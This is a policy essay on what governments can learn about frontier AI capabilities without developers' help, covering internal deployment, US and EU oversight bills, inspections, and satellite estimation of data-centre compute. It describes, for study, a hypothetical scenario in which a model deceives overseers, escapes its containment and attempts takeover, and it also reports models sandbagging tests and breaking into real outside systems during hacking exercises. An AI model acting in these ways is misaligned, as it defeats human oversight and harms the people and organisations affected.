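# What states can learn about AI capabilities without the developers' cooperation

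## What a state needs to know to recognise an AI emergency

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems write software, help with scientific research and find security flaws, and some governments have begun to plan for the possibility that one becomes dangerous faster than ordinary regulation can respond. An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system's capabilities or conduct threaten grave harm soon enough to call for exceptional state action. To recognise one, a state needs capability evidence, which is anything that bears on what an AI system can do, from a test score to the size of a data centre. The companies hold most of the best evidence, so a government deciding whether an emergency exists may have to rely on what they tell it, unless it can learn enough by other means.

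### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds them. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model learned, often billions or trillions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, and closed if customers can reach it only through the developer's own service.

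Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

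Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping with dangerous tasks. They are easier to remove from an open-weight model, and no one can recall the weights after release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.

### Why the companies know first

Companies learn about a new model's abilities before states do, largely because of the order in which they work. They first pre-train a rough base model on a huge body of text and other data. Staff then alternate between further training and tests until the results satisfy them. The people who run those tests are the first to see a new ability, while the model still exists only inside the company.

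The developer then uses its best model internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in offensive hacking, to internal use on February 24, 2026, and published its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, on April 7. By then, staff had learned a good deal from using the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) notes that Anthropic later reported a fourfold average gain in productivity among its staff, a figure outsiders know because the company chose to publish it.

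The internal version of a model can also be more powerful than the public one, even when the weights are much the same. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions read the company's code or launch training runs. A government that buys access to the public product is therefore testing a more restricted system. Internal use also doesn't prompt the user reports, press coverage, and analysis by researchers and competitors that follow a public release.

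The gap could widen. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that researchers' labor is the scarcest in an AI company, so a system that can do their work is most valuable inside the company. A company with such a system pulls further ahead of its competitors and has less reason to release it. They expect that some advanced systems will only ever be used internally. This forecast is based on incentives, and revenue from customers is an incentive to release, but even one system kept internal would leave a government with nothing to buy or download.

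### A loss of control, seen from inside and outside

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described in detail how an emergency might unfold, to test whether the US federal government would notice it. Their first scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction.

The scenario starts with a company whose last model matched human experts on every software-engineering benchmark that existed in 2024 and made the company's AI research two to three times faster. Its new model, still in development, speeds up research tenfold by preliminary estimates. The company fears that a less cautious competitor will get there first, so it lets the model take over a substantial part of its AI research. Tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, can tell when someone is testing it, and can find new flaws in the software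 that contains it. The model also proposes improvements to its own containment, which look sound but which staff cannot properly check.

In one scenario, the safety team asks for a slower pace, and the leadership refuses. Thousands of experiments follow, which fewer and fewer people understand, and after a few days to a few months the AI system has far surpassed the best human scientists. It persuades executives to give it more compute and deploy it more widely. Finally, it attempts a takeover, perhaps by setting up a smaller AI system in a remote data center, which releases an engineered pathogen disguised as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak.

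Wasil and colleagues themselves call that ending quite unlikely. The opening is harder to dismiss, because companies have announced it as a goal. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic's fourfold gain is related to the scenario's tenfold speed-up but differs from it, because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to finish. Only a developer is in a position to make measurements of this kind.

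Which of the signs could an outsider have seen? Taking them in order:

| Sign in the scenario | Who sees it first | What an outsider could see without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model matches experts at software engineering | Company staff | The same thing, once the model is on sale |
| The company runs very large amounts of compute | The company and its suppliers | Chip purchases, buildings and power use, but not the work the chips are doing |
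| AI research speeds up tenfold | Company staff | At most a quickening of releases, if the company keeps releasing |
| The model nears reliable deception and finds flaws in its containment | Staff who run the tests | Nothing, short of a leak |
| The safety team and the leadership fall out | Company staff | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| A smaller system starts up in a remote data center | Perhaps the operator of that data center | An unexplained customer or workload, after control has gone |
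| A pathogen spreads | Hospitals and health agencies | The outbreak, with a misleading cause |

An outsider can get reasonably good evidence at the beginning and at the end. The early evidence shows a strong company with many chips, but that describes several companies at any time and doesn't justify emergency measures. The later evidence arrives too late. According to Wasil and colleagues, the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration. At that point, almost all the signs that would single out this company are visible only from inside it.

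Wasil and colleagues list five ways to detect the danger: interviews with employees, tests of models, formal reports from companies, whistleblowers, and open-source intelligence, such as monitoring forums, newsletters and hardware purchases. For an unreleased model, only open-source intelligence requires neither the company's cooperation nor a source inside it. Formal reporting had a gap even at its strongest. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to share the results of safety tests, but not to report an alarming ability that staff noticed during ordinary work. Wasil and colleagues therefore rely mainly on government interviewers and inspectors inside the companies.

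Even with more data, a state has to know beforehand which facts would count as alarming. In the scenario, some national security officials have heard of runaway AI research and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below other threats. A concerned junior official might report the tenfold speed-up to a superior who sees it only as good news for American industry.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

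That judgment has political as well as technical stakes. Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt the system's development and secure its weights in the first 48 hours, and they think nationalisation of AI development would probably follow. Somebody must first decide that the danger is real. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later took part in Nazi rule, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By the exception he meant a case of extreme peril that no existing law can describe in advance, and he held that the sovereign decides both whether such a case exists and what to do about it. One can reject Schmitt's taste for unchecked executive power and still accept that the two decisions belong together. If only a company can tell whether its system has become dangerous, the government keeps the legal right to declare an emergency,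 but the company holds part of the power to do so. It can keep quiet, or it can raise an alarm, perhaps about a competitor's project, that no official can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks useless or harmful measures and waiting for proof leaves society exposed. In the scenario, waiting uses up the only days or months in which a halt would work. A false alarm could shut down a harmless project, and people would be more likely to doubt the next warning.

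### Four questions

What the state needs to know comes down to four questions:

1. Does a large AI project exist?
2. What can released models do?
3. What can unreleased models do?
4. What is a model actually doing?

A state can detect a large AI project partly from physical evidence, because so many chips need buildings and electricity. Anyone who can download a released model's weights or pay for access can test its abilities, although the results may come late. In another of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help to make biological weapons, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. A government laboratory could confirm the danger by then, but it could not withdraw the published weights.

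Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which unreleased internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how companies use them. The last question, about conduct, needs different evidence, because a government could have every test score for a model and still not know that the model was copying itself to another data center that night. The developer holds most of the records that would show this for a closed model, while whoever is running the model holds them if it is open-weight.

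### Where the evidence comes from, and how to judge it

A state can gather some evidence itself by photographing sites, testing open-weight models, buying access to closed ones, or spying. Other evidence comes from third parties such as chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, which know what they have sold and to whom, though the developer may be one of their best customers.

Compelled disclosure is evidence that a developer must hand over by law. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper find that this act and New York's similar RAISE Act are weak because they call for quarterly summaries without the underlying test data and provide no independent way to verify them. A proposed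 federal law would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a system used only inside the company.

The remaining source is developer cooperation, the access or information that a company chooses to give and could refuse next time. This cooperation can be extensive. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, describes how the group examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have also let government testers in Britain and the United States try to break non-public versions of their safeguards.

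Four standards make such different sources comparable.

- **Coverage** is the number of the four questions on which a source sheds light, and the number of developers for which it does so.
- **Timeliness** is whether the evidence arrives while the state can still act. If the dangerous phase lasts weeks, a quarterly summary can miss it. Incident reports are faster (72 hours in New York, 15 days in California, 24 hours in both where death or serious injury is imminent), but the clock starts only after something has gone wrong.
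- **Resistance to deception** is how hard the evidence is to fake or hide. The deceiver may be a company or a foreign state, and it may also be the model: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models performed below their real ability in tests, and notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.
- **Independence from the developer** is whether the evidence would still arrive if the company refused to help. It does not guarantee accuracy. A company can disguise a building that a satellite photographs, and a voluntary disclosure can be perfectly honest.

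The same source can score differently for different states. By one count in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China 24.2%. A government that hosts a leading developer can pass a law like California's or send inspectors. One that hosts none can set conditions for selling in its market, as the European Union does, but those conditions have much less force over a model that isn't sold there. Kwon and Casper observe that the EU's code of practice requires the detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents after they happen.

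## Four views on whether a state can know without the companies

Four views recur in the debate about how a government could find out what AI systems can do. The first is that evidence from outside the companies gives useful warning. The second is that only access inside the companies is enough, and the third is that the state must own the means of testing. The fourth is that the developers themselves may not know what their systems can do, in which case a government with inside access would mostly come to share their uncertainty. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, and some of the proposals below combine two.

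### Outside evidence gives useful warning

A large AI project is hard to hide because it involves chip sellers, shippers and banks. The company then has to sell access to the model to recover its costs. A watchful state could therefore get one warning during construction and another when the product is released.

Work on treaty verification covers the first of these warnings in the most detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways countries could detect violations of an agreement that limited AI training or the size of data centers. A state can use five of them without the suspected country's consent. Of the other five, three need on-site inspectors and two need agreed rules for chips.

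Satellite imagery is one of the five methods. A state that can measure how much electricity reaches a data center can also roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform. Customs records might show a surge of advanced chips into a region whose known sites could not use them all, and banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. The remaining method is to reward whistleblowers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point to the US program for reporting securities fraud, which paid $83 million to three whistleblowers who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

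Each method can be evaded. A government hiding a project could build the data center inside a power plant, pump its heat into a lake, buy through shell companies, use older or home-made chips, and keep the staff small. Wasil, Reed and colleagues write that "no single method is foolproof" and recommend layering the methods so that one covers another's gaps. The government they imagine is also harder to detect than most targets. A private developer seeking investors and customers has little reason to hide a data center, so a state should find companies' sites more easily than a hostile government's.

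Finding an oversized data center is enough to establish a violation under a treaty, but it answers only the first of the four questions for a government that fears an emergency. Of the five methods, only the insider can reveal much about what a model can do. Inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity even to find out whether a forbidden training run had taken place at a known site.

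States have to learn the rest by testing the product, and the company decides when to release it. For Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was six weeks. Such a delay matters little if the danger builds over several generations of models, each somewhat better at hacking than the last, because tests of one generation are a fair guide to the next. But it matters a great deal in the loss-of-control scenario, where the dangerous phase might last only days, and there is no product to test if the company keeps the system internal.

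Few people therefore claim that outside evidence is enough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues call the five methods "a valuable starting point", and the other half of their list consists of methods that need someone's agreement. Outside evidence may still be most of what a government can get if it hosts no leading developer.

### Only access inside the companies will do

A company's researchers may notice a worrying trend in a model before anyone has designed a test for it. Wasil and colleagues, whose emergency-preparedness paper supplied the loss-of-control scenario, therefore propose that a government agency interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. Regulators in nuclear security and aviation hold similar interviews. Interviewers can ask what has surprised researchers lately, which is information that no outside source provides.

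Their other proposals would give the government information between interviews. Auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, and see security-relevant information. The government would also staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In the scenario, some employees are alarmed enough to report what they see, but they don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

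For the officials who receive the reports, Wasil and colleagues suggest an AI emergency unit, regular drills and "red lines" agreed in advance. Red lines would help with the superior who mistakes a tenfold speed-up for good news, because someone would already have listed it as a reason to act.

In 2024 all such access was voluntary, and much of the argument since then has been about making it compulsory. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders, signed by Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many other organisations (ARI 2026). The signers welcome the companies' recent voluntary commitments but object that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They write that lawmakers lack "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop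 the premature development of superintelligence, makes a similar argument in its commentary on the bill that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Without a duty to disclose, MIRI writes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, "the government can't confidently know what capabilities are being created" before release. MIRI wants companies to report before training begins or before they use a system internally.

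By December 2026 the US Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a program for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who would carry out the evaluations.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main power over the companies |
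|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Government safety standards that a model must meet, and the power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A license: no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

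The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Wasil and colleagues wanted. Its sponsors published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on December 2. Jacobs said the aim was a system in which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators would test a model before the company began using it internally, so they would see it at about the time the safety team in the scenario begins to worry.

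The draft also bears directly on runaway AI research. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would be of little use unless someone could measure the growth, and the companies hold the measurements.

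Timing is the draft's weak point. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the evaluators are also delayed, the government would have no staff of its own able to recognise a dangerous model during the first year and a half of its power to stop one.

Senator Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to have "truly independent monitors within the AI companies," and that a law must bind every company, including those that would not volunteer (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, ties approval to release, so a company would have to show a model to somebody before selling it. This gives the government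 strong leverage over products, but not over models that a company never intends to release.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

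European Union law already provides powers of this kind. Article 91 of the AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these powers.

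LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on models. The Commission's leverage comes from the Act, since neither its guidelines nor the code of practice that OpenAI and others signed is binding in itself. But the Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's new powers may therefore not reach a model that a company in California keeps to itself.

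Even with a legal right to access, a regulator might obtain little more than a paying customer does. By April 2026 the Commission had drafted an implementing regulation on detailed arrangements. In a paper citing that draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, warned that outside evaluators usually get only the programming interface. They can send questions and read answers, but they cannot examine the weights or the activity inside the model. In one evaluation the institute discusses, nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance by the model without seeing its internal reasoning.

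The strongest objection to relying on inside access is that the US government can station inspectors in San Francisco but not in Beijing. Inspectors also depend on a company to show them the right model and on employees to speak freely, so they reduce the state's reliance on the company's word without ending it.

### The state must own the means

An auditor who works inside a company can still depend on that company for the job. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors." The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so the companies will again choose their own examiners. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and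 fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer pay them.

A government could also do the testing itself, with its own staff and computers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raises this option in a commentary on a proposed framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute argues that with only about five frontier developers to cover, government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent." It offers this only as a choice for policymakers, and outright advocates of government testing are harder to find than advocates of inside access. The SAFE AI Act would also use government staff as evaluators.

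Independence is one part of the argument. Another is that a state writing its own tests can keep the questions private, so no developer can train a model on them. Running the tests also teaches its staff how results can mislead, so they can better judge the results companies send in. And the state will already have these staff in an emergency, when there is no time to recruit.

The United Kingdom has some ability to study AI models itself through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In the summer of 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.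 The institute's staff observed this behaviour themselves and published their report on August 4, without waiting for Anthropic's assessment of what it meant, which followed in October.

Two details limit what this success shows. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the test depended on a version that ordinary customers could not buy. The institute had also deliberately left the exercise connected to the internet, as was then its standard practice, and a state that runs its own tests becomes responsible for any accidents they cause.

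The other difficulty is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement to pass government assessment can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it falls behind, officials must either delay products or allow their release without full assessment.

A state could also own the models themselves. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government might confine research on sufficiently dangerous systems to a highly secure national laboratory, with security clearances for key staff and computers cut off from outside networks. Their aim is to prevent theft, but a government that ran such a laboratory would also be the first to know what its systems could do, though it would know this only about its own systems. Unless the law banned private work at the same level, officials would still have to guess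 whether a company had got further, and a country that could not afford to build leading systems could not use this approach at all. A cheaper compromise, which some have proposed, is to have existing national laboratories assess the companies' models.

### The developers do not know either

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that the companies have the answer and the state lacks it. In the report, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This conclusion rests on a chain of eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic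 thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

The report also lists ways the company could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes. Relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. These doubts concern the same measurements a government would want to rely on.

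METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set out their findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

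The terms of the review limit what one can conclude from it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their effort as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have blocked publication or blacked out any passage, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Their severe criticism of Anthropic is easier to believe because the rules favored the company.

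A developer can also be unaware of simple facts about what its model has already done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how that search missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. These records included a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic had not known about for some seven months despite having the record of it. The company then went through about 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading by Claude, and found nothing else as serious.

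Some people outside the companies draw the same lesson about measurement. In a statement on the first FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman calls the technology "hard to measure." Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, and he proposes a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A government could just as reasonably conclude that it should fund research into better tests before more inspectors.

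METR's own experience suggests that access is still useful. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went much deeper, drawing on extensive non-public data that Anthropic had shared. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider working from public information would have had a hard time reaching either judgment. Preparation for an outside review also brought the fourth break-in to light.

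Access, then, can help a state learn some of what it doesn't know, but the rest is harder to learn. If the main reason to believe a model is safe is that it can't yet do much harm, that reason weakens as models improve, and neither the company nor its reviewers have shown that they have another. A state that waits for a developer to be certain before declaring an emergency may therefore be waiting for certainty that the developer doesn't have.

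### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement turns on matters of fact, and evidence on eight questions would move a reasonable person from one view towards another.

1. Can a state find large AI computing sites on its own, including those whose owners try to hide them? If it can't, warning from outside fails at the first step.
2. How much does computing power reveal about capability? The more two companies can differ in what they get from the same chips, the less a count of chips is worth.
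3. What do tests of open-weight models show about the frontier? A state can run these without asking anyone, but the most capable models may be well ahead of them.
4. What can a government learn by testing closed models as a customer, when safeguards stand between the tester and the model's full ability?
5. Are government testing bodies independent of the companies they test, or do they rely on access that a company could withdraw after an unwelcome result?
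6. Could national laboratories give the state its own view of the frontier, at a price and speed that make them more than a symbol?
7. What can intelligence collection and company insiders add about unreleased models, where the other outside sources are weakest?
8. When something alarming did happen in 2026, did outsiders notice before the companies told them?

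## Can a state find large AI computing sites on its own?

A state can find the largest sites on its own. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public directory of AI data centers compiled from satellite images, local permits and news. In late November 2026 the directory covered 99 sites. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computing equipment. The institute can't compel anyone to hand over documents, so a government could match its results without special powers. The same methods work much less well on small or deliberately hidden sites.

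### From a news story to a building

A search usually starts from a written source, such as the company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts listed in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, staff searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

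From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so analysts look for equipment outside the building. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, usually stand around the walls or on the roof. Backup generators stand nearby in rows, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A warehouse may have one of these but is unlikely to have all of them.

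Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take free images often enough to show when land was cleared and a roof was finished, but the images are too coarse to show individual cooling fans. To count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

Permits can provide details that the images don't show. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, the owner's name and even blueprints. The generators' combined power often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly below that. The company writes these documents, but it is legally required to disclose the information, under the kind of rule that predates AI regulation. Local governments differ in how much they publish, and outside the United States there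 may be nothing online.

Evidence of a site also appears well before it begins operating. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, land clearing began in November 2021, more than two years before the first building began operating in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to the power of the computers. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The institute then calculates:

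IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the servers and networking equipment can draw. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, the institute multiplies IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, which it sets at 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

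Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the memory, ordinary processors and networking that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. No photograph shows which chips are inside, so the institute usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Because chips differ in speed, it converts the result to a common unit:

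H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number of H100-equivalents is the total computing capacity divided by the peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from these figures. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the estimate from the photograph.

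The fan count was impressively accurate, but it confirms only the cooling capacity, not how much power the chips can draw. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and the power of the whole facility, so with Google's ratio of 1.2 the first formula would give the building at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's entry for the site gives each of the three finished buildings 79 MW and doesn't explain the difference. Spare cooling capacity may account for part of it.

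The type of chip matters just as much. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,454 watts with both overheads, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip ownership. A 79 MW building full of H100s would therefore hold about 54,000. Google uses its own chips, and the directory lists the first Omaha building at 40,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the third building, which has the same power and probably opened around June 2026, at 111,000. An analyst who estimated the electricity perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could therefore be wrong about computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

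### Accuracy and coverage

According to its own analysis, Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases, so an estimate of 100 MW means the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140 MW. Its model predicted cooling capacity almost exactly in the two cases where the true figure was available. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, it had partly tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites.

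The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the institute mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Using several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the institute compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

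A factor of 1.4 is good enough for a government that wants to know whether someone is building on the scale of the leading developers. Sites missing from the map are a harder problem. The institute estimated that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

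Most of the missing sites may not be secret. The institute has looked mainly in the United States and at sites that opened in 2024 or later, starting with the largest. It warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 46% is therefore what a small research group has found so far with public sources, and a state with more analysts should find more. How much more is unclear, because outsiders don't know what share of the rest would be as easy to find.

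### When images and paperwork disagree

Satellite images also let a government check what it has been told. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the builder, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appears to have been nearing completion only in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the company also changed its schedule. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April that an "initial project phase"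 would be complete in December 2026.

Officials had permitted the AI developer xAI to install 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the limit of 15 set by a new permit. The flight had been commissioned to look at the turbines, so someone already suspected a problem before the photographs were taken.

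Neither company was hiding a data center. Khazna overstated its progress, whereas a government looking for a secret project has to worry about understatement. The location of Colossus was well known in Memphis. The cases show that a state can catch a false statement about a site it is already watching.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's practice is consistent with both positions. It identifies chip types mostly from sales data, and its power figures are for capacity, while average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

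Thermal images might show how much of a site is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells them, published one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel. The heat on chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site were running. Payload, a space-industry news outlet, reports that SatVu pitches its images as a way for investors to see a data center come online before its owner announces it. SatVu says that in 2026 its second satellite, HotSat-2, photographed a restarted refinery in Cuba before anyone had publicly acknowledged the restart.

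This evidence comes from the vendor, SatVu, and the Rockdale image was probably an easy case. SatVu did not name the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a bitcoin mine that uses 700 MW. Heat also shows only that machines are running, so a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster of the same size could look much alike from orbit.

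### How small a site can a state miss?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
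| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same |
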